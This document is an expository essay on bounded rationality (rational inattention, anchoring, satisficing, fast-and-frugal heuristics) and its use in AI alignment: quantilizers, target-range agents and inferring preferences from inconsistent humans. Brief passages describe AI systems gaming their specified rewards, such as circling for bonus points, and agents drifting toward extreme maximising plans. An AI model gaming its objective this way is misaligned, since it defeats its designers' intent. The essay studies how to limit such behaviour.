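A developer who fine-tunes a model supplies the default. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced around 2000, the agent instead sets its own default by deciding what to find out. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay worked out what this implies for choices from a list.

Their agent does not know the payoffs v₁ to vₙ of its options but has beliefs about them. Before choosing, it can investigate anything, in as much detail as it likes. It pays λ for each unit by which it expects to reduce its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle the matter. If the payoffs are in fact v, it chooses option i with probability

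Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰e^(vⱼ/λ)

This is the earlier formula with β = 1/λ. The default Pᵢ⁰ is the probability that the agent chooses option i, averaged over all the payoffs it considers possible. The agent sets these defaults to suit its beliefs, so an option that looks good in advance gets a high default.

Modelling choice as a trade-off between utility and information cost solves the problem of the red and blue buses. An agent who knows that the two buses are identical treats them as one option, so adding the second doesn't reduce the share of people who drive. If the agent instead knows that one bus is fast and the other slow, but not which is which, it may ignore a medium-speed train and try to find out which bus to take.

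The theory also implies that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no random-utility model allows. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a farmer knows that one year in four is wet.

| Crop | Dry year (75%) | Wet year (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rice | 0 | 1 |
| Grapes | 2 | −2 |

If the farmer can grow only wheat or rice, learning for certain whether the year will be wet costs 0.28, but switching to rice in wet years raises her average payoff by only 0.125. Less thorough research isn't worth its cost either, so she always plants wheat. Once grapes are available, perfect information would raise her average payoff from 1 to 1.75. She now studies the forecast and plants grapes in about 99% of dry years and rice in about 99% of wet ones. Adding grapes gives her a reason to check the weather, so she goes from never planting rice to planting it a quarter of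 the time.

The attraction effect is different because the added option is clearly worse than one of the others. Matějka and McKay's agent never chooses an option it knows to be worse in every state, and adding one leaves its choices among the other options unchanged unless it changes the agent's beliefs. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) extends the theory to agents for whom telling the options apart also has an information cost. These agents sometimes choose an inferior option by mistake, and they lean towards the most common kind of option around them.

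The theory also predicts that people will be more careful when the stakes are higher, because doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving λ. In Sims's version, the agent has a fixed capacity for information, so it cannot respond to higher stakes by increasing its total attention.

### Anchoring as a good use of time

Resource rationality, a research programme that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies similar reasoning to the steps of human thought. A researcher describes the problem a person has to solve, lists the available mental procedures and the effort each requires, and works out which one best balances accuracy and effort. The researcher then compares that procedure's results with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two differ. The approach uses bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian defined for computer programs, to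 explain human behaviour.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests resource rationality as a single framework for biases that random noise cannot explain. Anchoring is one such bias. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Noise alone would spread people's answers without pulling the two groups towards different numbers.

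Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues explain anchoring bias as the result of stopping at a sensible time when adjusting an estimate. A person starts from the anchor and adjusts step by step. Each adjustment takes time, but later ones remove less error. In a simplified version, the anchor is 40 units from the right answer and each adjustment halves the distance, so the first removes 20 units of error and the second removes 10.

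| Cost of each adjustment | Cost of each unit of error | Best number of adjustments | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

In the first row, a fourth adjustment would remove 2.5 units of error at a cost of 3, so the person should stop while the estimate is still 5 units too close to the anchor. The model predicts more anchoring as the cost of time rises and less as the cost of error rises.

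Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested both predictions by controlling what participants knew and varying the cost of time and the cost of error separately. In two experiments, participants adjusted less when time cost more and more when errors cost more. This held for anchors participants came up with themselves and for anchors the experimenters provided. Earlier studies had often found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the influence of provided anchors, so the result for provided anchors needs more support than the result for self-generated ones. The model also explains only why people stop adjusting early, not why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune.

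### When any behaviour can look optimal

A critic can object that a theory with an adjustable cost explains too much. Suppose the diner orders the better dish only 5% of the time. At β = 1, that is optimal for someone whose default chance of ordering it is 1.9%. A suitable default can make any choice probabilities between 0 and 1 optimal, whatever the utilities. Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone can always construct an objective that makes a given policy optimal. Ortega and Braun run the risk of explaining too much when they suggest, in their treatment of the Allais paradox, that β may change with the context.

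Rational inattention has the same weakness if economists may choose the cost of information freely. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020) that, for any random-utility model in a broad class, some information cost produces the same choice probabilities under one given set of beliefs. Ordinary choice data cannot settle which cost is right because, as Caplin observes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016), they do not separate what people want from what they notice. A shopper who passes over the cheaper jam may not care about the price or may not have noticed it.

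The usual reply is to measure the costs separately or fix them in advance. If the diner's earlier orders show a default of 20% and a β of 1, the model predicts that she will order curry 65% of the time when it is worth 3 instead of 2. If she doesn't, the model is wrong about her, unless there is independent reason to think her β or her default changed. The anchoring experiments go further by setting the costs of time and error directly, although participants may also find adjustment tiring, and that cost is harder to observe.

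Laboratory tests of rational inattention can separate desires from perception, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows the true state. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh (2023) found in such tests that people attended more closely when the rewards for doing so were higher, as the general theory predicts. But the way their attention responded did not fit a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy, the cost from which Matějka and McKay derive their formula. A more flexible cost function fitted better, but it rules out fewer patterns of behaviour.

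## Good-enough choice and simple rules

Simon's satisficing agent takes the first option that meets a minimum standard, which Simon called the agent's aspiration level. An agent that weighs utility against the cost of information, by contrast, is still looking for an optimum.

### Satisficing as a search procedure

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides what price she would accept and sells to the first buyer who offers it. On Simon's account, aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not, so she asks for more if she gets many offers and for less if nobody comes close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon originally saw settling for a good-enough option as a poor substitute for maximising, for people who "have not the wits to maximize".

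In some problems, however, satisficing is the best policy there is. Suppose each look costs an agent 0.02 and turns up an option whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent already has an option worth t, the expected gain from one more look is

∫ₜ¹ (x − t) dx = (1 − t)²/2

The expected gain from looking at one more option equals the cost of 0.02 when the option in hand is worth 0.8, so the agent should accept the first option worth at least 0.8. One option in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 0.10. The accepted option is worth 0.90 on average, which leaves 0.80 after subtracting the search cost.

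| Rule | Average number of looks | Average value taken | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first option worth 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Accept the first option worth 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accept the first option worth 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Inspect 6 and take the best | 6 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Inspect 20 and take the best | 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Six is the best number of options to examine if the agent fixes the number in advance, but it then keeps looking even after a lucky find and stops even after a run of bad ones.

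A defender of expected utility can correctly point out that the threshold of 0.8 came from maximising, so an expected-utility maximiser will also satisfice here when searching reduces its payoff. Simon's agent differs in that it gets its aspiration level from experience. A rough figure is probably good enough, since any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 in the table leaves the agent with at least 0.75.

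The agent does need some idea of what is available. If the values lie between 0 and 0.5, an agent that insists on 0.8 will search forever. An agent that is unsure of the range has to learn from what it finds, and a single threshold may not work. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a 10% chance to values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the first option is worth 0.45, the agent should take it, because 0.45 is close to the maximum of the lower range and the chance of the higher range has dropped to about 5%. If the first option is worth 0.55, the agent should keep looking, because only the higher range contains such a value and the right threshold there is 0.8. No single threshold would lead the agent to accept 0.45 and refuse 0.55. Simon's rule of adjustment similarly raises the aspiration level after a good find.

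Some stopping rules need no probabilities. The economist John Hey described a "one-bounce rule", under which shoppers collect at least two quotes and stop as soon as one is worse than the one before. If the agent can go back to the better option, this rule leaves the agent with an average of 0.66 when values run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the best threshold. When values run from 0 to 0.5, the averages are 0.30 and 0.36.

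### Goals that cannot be added up

A house seller cares mainly about price, but many decisions involve several goals with no agreed way to trade them off against each other. The economist Reinhard Selten extended satisficing to such cases in his theory of aspiration adaptation. The agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal. If some option meets them all, the agent raises the level for the most urgent goal and looks again. If no option does, the agent lowers the level for a goal on which it is willing to accept less.

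Suppose a tenant wants a flat with three rooms, a rent of at most €1,200 and a journey to work of at most 30 minutes. If several flats qualify, she might lower her limit on the rent to €1,100. If none do, she might accept a 40-minute journey. She never has to say how many euros a minute is worth, so the procedure works even if she has preferential gaps. But the result can depend on which goals she starts with and which one she adjusts first.

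When machine learning engineers cannot combine several measures into one, they optimise one measure and require the others only to be good enough. For example, they might train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping its running time and false alarm rate below set limits.

### Predicting from a few cues

Simple rules can also help an agent judge which option is better. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study "fast and frugal" heuristics, which specify what information to look up, when to stop looking and how to decide. A baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without calculating the ball's path. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River used the same rule to judge that they could not reach a runway.

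Someone using the "take-the-best" heuristic chooses between two options by looking at one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable. They might use it to judge which of two cities is larger.

| Cue, most reliable first | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | no | no |
| Team in the top football league | yes | no |
| University | no | yes |
| Trade fair | no | yes |

The first cue doesn't separate the cities. The second favours A, so take-the-best picks A and ignores the rest. Equal weighting, or tallying, counts the cues favouring each city and picks B by two to one.

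Both rules discard information that a statistician would use. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested them against multiple regression, which calculates the weights that best fit the data. They used 20 real data sets, with questions such as which of two schools has the higher drop-out rate. Each method learned from half of the data and made predictions about the other half.

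| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data best but predicted the new data slightly worse than either simple rule. The usual explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance. A method's average squared error has three parts:

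error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they would change with a different sample. No method can remove the noise. Flexible methods have low bias, but with little data they have high variance because they also fit chance patterns in the sample.

Suppose the true weights of two unrelated cues are 1.2 and 0.8, the cues are measured on the same scale, and the noise has a variance of 1. Giving each cue a weight of 1 produces a squared bias of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and no variance. Regression has no bias, but its variance is about 2/(n − 3) with n observations. With 10 observations that is 0.29, so equal weights predict much better. The two methods perform equally well with 28 observations. With 103, regression's variance falls to 0.02 and it predicts clearly better.

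In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio with the simple rule of dividing the money equally. None of the 14 was consistently better. They estimated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform equal division with 25 assets.

Which rule works best depends on the environment, an idea that Gigerenzer's school calls ecological rationality. Tallying suits problems in which the cues are about equally useful, while take-the-best suits those in which each cue matters more than all the later ones together. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a crude rule can predict well when someone has picked the right cues. He predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. The result was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and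 for only 2 of the 30 happy ones.

The contests do not show that ignoring information is a good policy in general. Take-the-best looks up few cues, but someone must first rank the cues by reliability, and the number of cues looked up does not reflect that work. Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues found in 2003 that standard machine learning methods, which the original contests had not included, did just as well. A Bayesian can also get the benefit of bias by assuming at first that the weights are roughly equal and revising that assumption as data come in. Her predictions would be close to those of equal weighting after 10 observations and close to those of regression after 1,000. The simple rules beat a method that starts with no assumptions about the weights, but that does not show that they beat expected utility theory.

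### What counts as an error

The success of biased rules is relevant to an old dispute about human judgement. In their "heuristics and biases" programme, Kahneman and Tversky compare people's answers with those of logic and probability theory, and treat systematic departures as errors. Gigerenzer objects that a bias can make a judgement more accurate, and that a rule of thinking must meet "more important constraints than internal consistency".

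Kahneman and Tversky posed a problem about a hit-and-run accident caused by a cab in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies 80% of cabs correctly. In 100 accidents, he would rightly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. The chance that the cab was Blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Among several hundred people, the most common answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the small share of Blue cabs.

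Gigerenzer's side has shown that some of these errors depend on how experimenters ask the question. After reading a description of a politically active woman called Linda, many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. When Klaus Fiedler asked how many women like Linda would fit each description, the share who made this mistake fell from 77% to 27%. In a similar experiment, people ignored how common two professions were when they read the proportions, but took this into account when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves.

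Experience may explain other biases. People tend to think that three heads followed by a tail is more likely than four heads in a row, although the two are equally likely in four tosses. Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren pointed out in 2009 that people meet such sequences inside longer runs. In 20 tosses, three heads followed by a tail turns up at least once 75% of the time, and four heads in a row only 48%. But someone who has just seen three heads and bets on tails at worse than even odds is still making a mistake.

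Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that the dispute was largely about words. Part of it is, since both sides agree that heuristics are biased. But they also apply different standards, each of which suits a different kind of task. When the facts in a question determine the answer, as in the cab problem, a juror who says 80% has overestimated the evidence, even if the same habit serves him well elsewhere. Michael Birnbaum objected that even here the answer of 41% depends on an assumption about how witnesses behave, since a witness who knows that Blue cabs are rare might be slower to report one. When the task is to predict something unknown from limited data, the best test is how often the predictions come true, and the simple rules have done well on that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Gigerenzer's school still needs some consistency, because take-the-best requires a consistent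 ranking of cues.

### Can an AI system be content with enough?

Another reason for AI researchers to avoid maximising is that the goal they give a system may be wrong. In a boat-racing game, an AI system trained to score points kept circling to hit the same bonus and never finished the race. Simulated creatures meant to walk fast grew long legs and fell over, because falling counted as speed. Researchers call this specification gaming, and a system that settles for a moderate score has less reason to do it.

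In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser that gets no extra utility after the tenth paperclip would keep recounting them, since each recount makes it slightly more certain that there are ten.

Armstrong doubts that such an agent would remain moderate. It accepts any plan that meets its target, and a plan to build a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible would meet it easily. The house seller avoids this problem because ordinary offers reach her first and she takes the first good one. An AI system that searches through possible plans might come across an extreme one early, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer an ordinary one.

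### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that prefers ordinary plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. Her "quantilizer" works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, for example the probability that a person would take each action.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top actions, down to the point where their combined probability under the base distribution is q.
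4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1 the agent imitates people, and as q approaches zero it comes to choose the best action that a person might take. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the base distribution

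The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or which actions cause it. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility.

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to use any of 1,000 plans, which earn $1, $2 and so on up to $1,000. The most profitable plan also crashes the market and costs other people $20,000, a loss that the agent's utility function leaves out.

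| Agent | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected damage | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the trader | $500.50 | 0.1% | $20 | $480.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $950.50 | 1% | $200 | $750.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $995.50 | 10% | $2,000 | −$1,004.50 |
| Maximiser | $1,000 | 100% | $20,000 | −$19,000 |

With q = 0.1 the agent gets most of the available profit with a small fraction of the maximiser's risk. With q = 0.01 it earns $45 more but does ten times the damage. The designer has to choose q without knowing how bad the worst plans are. If the crash cost $1 million, even q = 0.1 would be far too risky.

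MIRI argues that quantilizers may also avoid turning themselves into maximisers. If a person would build a maximiser with probability one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would build one with probability at most one in 100 million. This argument depends on dangerous actions being very rare in the base distribution.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent with q = 0.1 makes three decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Treating the whole sequence as one action brings the limit back to a factor of 10, but the number of possible sequences quickly becomes too large to search.

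The method can also fail when ordinary actions have large effects that the utility function leaves out. Suppose people's actions do much unrecorded harm and an equal amount of unrecorded good. Someone who imitates them gets both, but a quantilizer might discard the good actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how much the utility function can underrate an action. If there is a limit only to how much it can overrate one, either imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

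Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, a player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true score penalised. The quantilizers learned by copying the recordings of human play with the highest misleading scores.

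The quantilizers achieved a better true score than the maximiser in all three games. However, a quantilizer did much better than an agent that copied all the recordings only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even in pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. One possible reason is a lack of data, since a quantilizer with q = 0.25 had only 95 of the 380 pinball recordings to learn from. The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the base distribution exactly, and these agents had to estimate it.

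### Target ranges instead of maxima

A quantilizer still treats more utility as better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) removes that assumption. Its agent receives a range of acceptable results and must make the expected result fall inside it.

With a single quantity, the agent meets its target on average by choosing between actions at random, with set probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, which yield 6, 11 and 14 crates on average, and its target is 10. It first picks a route by any criterion its designers like, perhaps the 11-crate route because it is the quietest. It then assigns just enough probability to a route on the other side of the target to bring the average to 10. Taking the 11-crate route with probability 0.8 and the 6-crate route with probability 0.2 gives 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 ×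 6 = 10.

If the task has several stages, the agent works out a new target after each one. Suppose the robot's route is equally likely to lead to a poor depot or a rich one. Depending on its actions, it can collect an average of between 2 and 10 crates at the poor depot and between 6 and 22 at the rich one. At the start of the route, it can therefore expect between 4 and 16, and its target of 10 is halfway between them. The robot then aims for the halfway point at whichever depot it reaches, which is 6 at the poor depot and 14 at the rich one. These average 10, so it meets the original target. When the target is a range, the algorithm moves the range in a similar way and shrinks it if it does not fit.

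The same method works for several quantities at once. A shopper can set a target of ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Like Selten's tenant, she doesn't have to convert fruit and money into one score. The target can also consist of probabilities, such as at least a 90% chance of delivering on time and at most a 1% chance of breaking anything. Dima and colleagues proved that their agent meets any target within its reach, provided it first finds a set of reference plans whose expected results surround a point in the target. They could not prove how long finding these plans takes, but in their experiments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. They also assume that the agent has a correct model of its environment and never returns to a situation it has left.

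An agent instructed to achieve "at least" some amount may not behave like an ordinary satisficer. As its target range shrinks from stage to stage, the upper end can fall below the best possible result, and the agent then avoids that result.

Meeting the target on average does not rule out extreme actions. A gamble with a 1% chance of 1,000 crates and a 99% chance of none has an expected result of 10. Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's remaining freedom to prefer actions that make the result less variable, stay close to a default policy, or avoid situations from which the agent could cause great disorder. They measure closeness to the default by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Ortega and Braun do. They advise against maximising any of these safety scores, since that could bring back the problem they set out to avoid. Instead, the agent picks at random, with a higher probability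 for actions that score well. The proof covers only the totals in the target range, so nothing guarantees that these preferences will stop the agent from collecting its ten crates in a harmful way.

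## Learning goals from people who are not consistent

Quantilizers and target ranges limit the harm an AI system can do with a badly specified goal. Designers can also have the system infer the goal from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. But those choices vary with timing, wording and the other options available, so the system needs a way to distinguish what people want from their mistakes.

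### From choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour instead of a reward function. The system watches someone act and looks for a reward function R that would explain the behaviour, usually with some form of Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the plausibility of the reward function before the system has seen any behaviour. P(behaviour | R) is the probability that someone with that reward function would act this way, and it depends on a model of how people choose. IRL methods usually assume either that people act optimally or that they follow Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen at random.

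Developers of language models mostly use people's comparisons between pairs of answers instead. A reward model learns a score r for each answer that fits these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Developers who fit a reward model to raters' comparisons treat each comparison as a Boltzmann choice between two options. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model but assumes the same choice rule.

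Because raters judge finished answers, the developers don't need a theory of how people plan. But the method treats any tendency the raters share as a preference, so a shared bias becomes part of the goal. If the raters prefer A only because it is longer and looks thorough, A still scores 1.1 higher. Random mistakes only narrow the gap between the scores.

### A walk past the donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how IRL can go wrong when people are present-biased, meaning that they give extra weight to whatever is available now. In a common model of this bias, hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 takes the $100.

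Their main character, Alice, is looking for lunch. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 19 to her and donuts are worth 10. The café is six blocks away, and the direct route passes a donut shop after four. A detour that avoids the shop takes eight blocks. With k = 1 and one unit of delay per block, she values her options as follows.

| Where Alice is | Donuts | Café, direct route | Café, detour |
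|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2.0 | 19/7 = 2.7 | 19/9 = 2.1 |
| At the donut shop | 10/1 = 10 | 19/3 = 6.3 | – |

Alice does not foresee that she will change her mind, so she sets off for the café by the direct route and ends up eating donuts. Beth has the same tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes the detour.

Suppose a system sees one person eat donuts twice and reach the café once, although the café meal is worth 9 more to her than the donuts. If the system assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and ignores the walking, it calculates that donuts are worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more to her than the meal. A delivery service that acted on this result would keep bringing her donuts.

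Evans and colleagues gave their own model a similar record of three lunches, in which the one visit to the café involved a detour. A version that assumed no present bias inferred that the person preferred donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The full version, which allowed for several strengths of bias, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same record, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Both results are close to an even split, so three lunches are weak evidence even with a better model.

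The routes also have other explanations. When people knew nothing about Alice's earlier lunches, they were more likely to suggest that she hadn't known about a closer branch of the donut shop, or liked the second branch better, than that she had given in to temptation.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

More observations would rule out some of these explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that others would remain however much the system observed. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour. Suppose it could predict exactly what Alice would do in every possible situation, including that she would go into the donut shop when she reached it. There would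 still be at least four ways to explain her behaviour.

| Reading | Reward for going in | Reward for walking on | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 10 | 19, after a delay | gives extra weight to immediate rewards |
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | goes in whatever the rewards are |

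We can extend the fully rational reading to Alice's whole life by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational reading reverses the signs of both the rewards and the planner. Both constructions start from a complete list of her actions, so neither can make a wrong prediction. But the three readings imply very different ways to help her. On the first reading, a system should help Alice get past the donut shop. On the fully rational reading, it should help her do whatever she already does, and on the anti-rational reading, it should try to stop her.

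When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's behaviour takes a million bits. Any program that produces a planner and reward function explaining her behaviour can be turned into a program for the behaviour itself by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The fully rational reading needs only the program for her behaviour and an instruction to reward whatever that program outputs, perhaps 1,000,100 bits. It is therefore within 200 bits of the simplest possible explanation, and a similar argument covers the anti-rational and indifferent readings.

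Reversing signs also takes very few bits, so every sensible explanation of a person has an opposite that is almost as simple. The proof assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. Their evidence is informal. A full account of someone's biases must include many details, such as why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, as the dispute over Allais's paradox showed. But the main problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because the system still can't tell a goal from its opposite.

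Suppose a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and believe that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his cards are even better. These goals are opposites, but either would explain the call. We could probably find out which goal she has by watching her in other games, but only because we already assume a good deal about what people want and how they reason.

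Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that no system can learn them from observation alone. Asking people what they want still requires these assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. To learn from an answer, the system must assume that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is reasonable, but someone has to build it into the system.

### Modelling known biases

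One such assumption is that people have the biases that psychologists have documented. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what a system gains by modelling these biases correctly. They simulated people, because real people have a mixture of biases and nobody knows their true reward functions. Their eight kinds of irrationality included random error, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness.

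In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested revealed more about the reward function than rational behaviour did, at least at some level of severity. Loss aversion was the exception. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

Random errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 or 3 units of utility, and a system is trying to infer which from a person's choices. A rational person always picks A, so her choices don't reveal the size of the difference. Someone who follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the system can tell which after observing enough choices.

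Short-sightedness can have the same effect. In a driving simulation, the system had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Some of these put more weight on speed than others. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. Those who planned three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The system typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50% when drivers planned three steps ahead, but 25% when they planned seven, which is no better than guessing.

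These gains require a roughly correct model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the system assume Boltzmann choice for people with other biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour, because it became confident in the wrong answer. In many cases, a system that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong severity still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice.

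Even a correct model of how a person makes decisions may not be enough to infer their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that IRL generally cannot learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's reward function to identify the best policy for that person. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding, since irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour and still leave important questions unanswered.

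### Learning the biases from data

A list of known biases will also miss some. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn the planner along with the rewards. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

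They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people, who moved around a grid towards good squares and away from bad ones. The system then inferred the rewards and planned its own route. The table shows the share of the maximum reward it earned, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are perfectly rational | 67% |
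| Assume Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Start from a rational planner, then adjust it to the data | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from no starting point | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. With a mild assumption about rationality, learning did better than either fixed model. However, the neural network planned imprecisely. For perfectly rational people, an exact planning algorithm earned 98%, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning biases. But the exact algorithm did much worse when its assumption about people was wrong, earning only 9% when they followed Boltzmann choice.

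The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong. Someone may be impulsive about food and careful about money, and a system that learned her biases from her food shopping might misread what she wants from her savings.

### Assuming that people do their best

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality could supply the missing assumption, which is that people pursue their goals as well as their limited time and attention allow. A system using this assumption could give more weight to decisions made after long thought, and predict errors that nobody has yet listed.

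Assuming that people use their limited resources well would rule out the anti-rational reading, because working hard to achieve the opposite of one's goals wastes them. It would not rule out the fully rational reading, in which Alice's only goal at each moment is to do what she does, because she achieves that goal perfectly with almost no thought. The system therefore also needs assumptions about what people are likely to want, such as food, health or company.

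Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that many biases might make sense in the environment in which humans evolved, but that explaining them this way assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. Almost any behaviour can look optimal if researchers assume a suitable cost of thinking, so they would have to measure these costs independently. Resource rationality narrows the possible explanations, but an AI system would still have to rely on people's judgement about which goals are plausible.

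### The same dispute in economics

Economists face a version of this problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally took people's choices as the standard, but this standard gives no clear answer when the choices conflict. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to keep choice as the standard without assuming consistency. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances.

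If Alice always prefers either lunch to going hungry, the rule ranks both the café and the donuts above no lunch. But she chooses the café at the start of the route and the donuts at the shop door, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The ranking is therefore incomplete, and the more often circumstances change people's choices, the fewer pairs of options it ranks.

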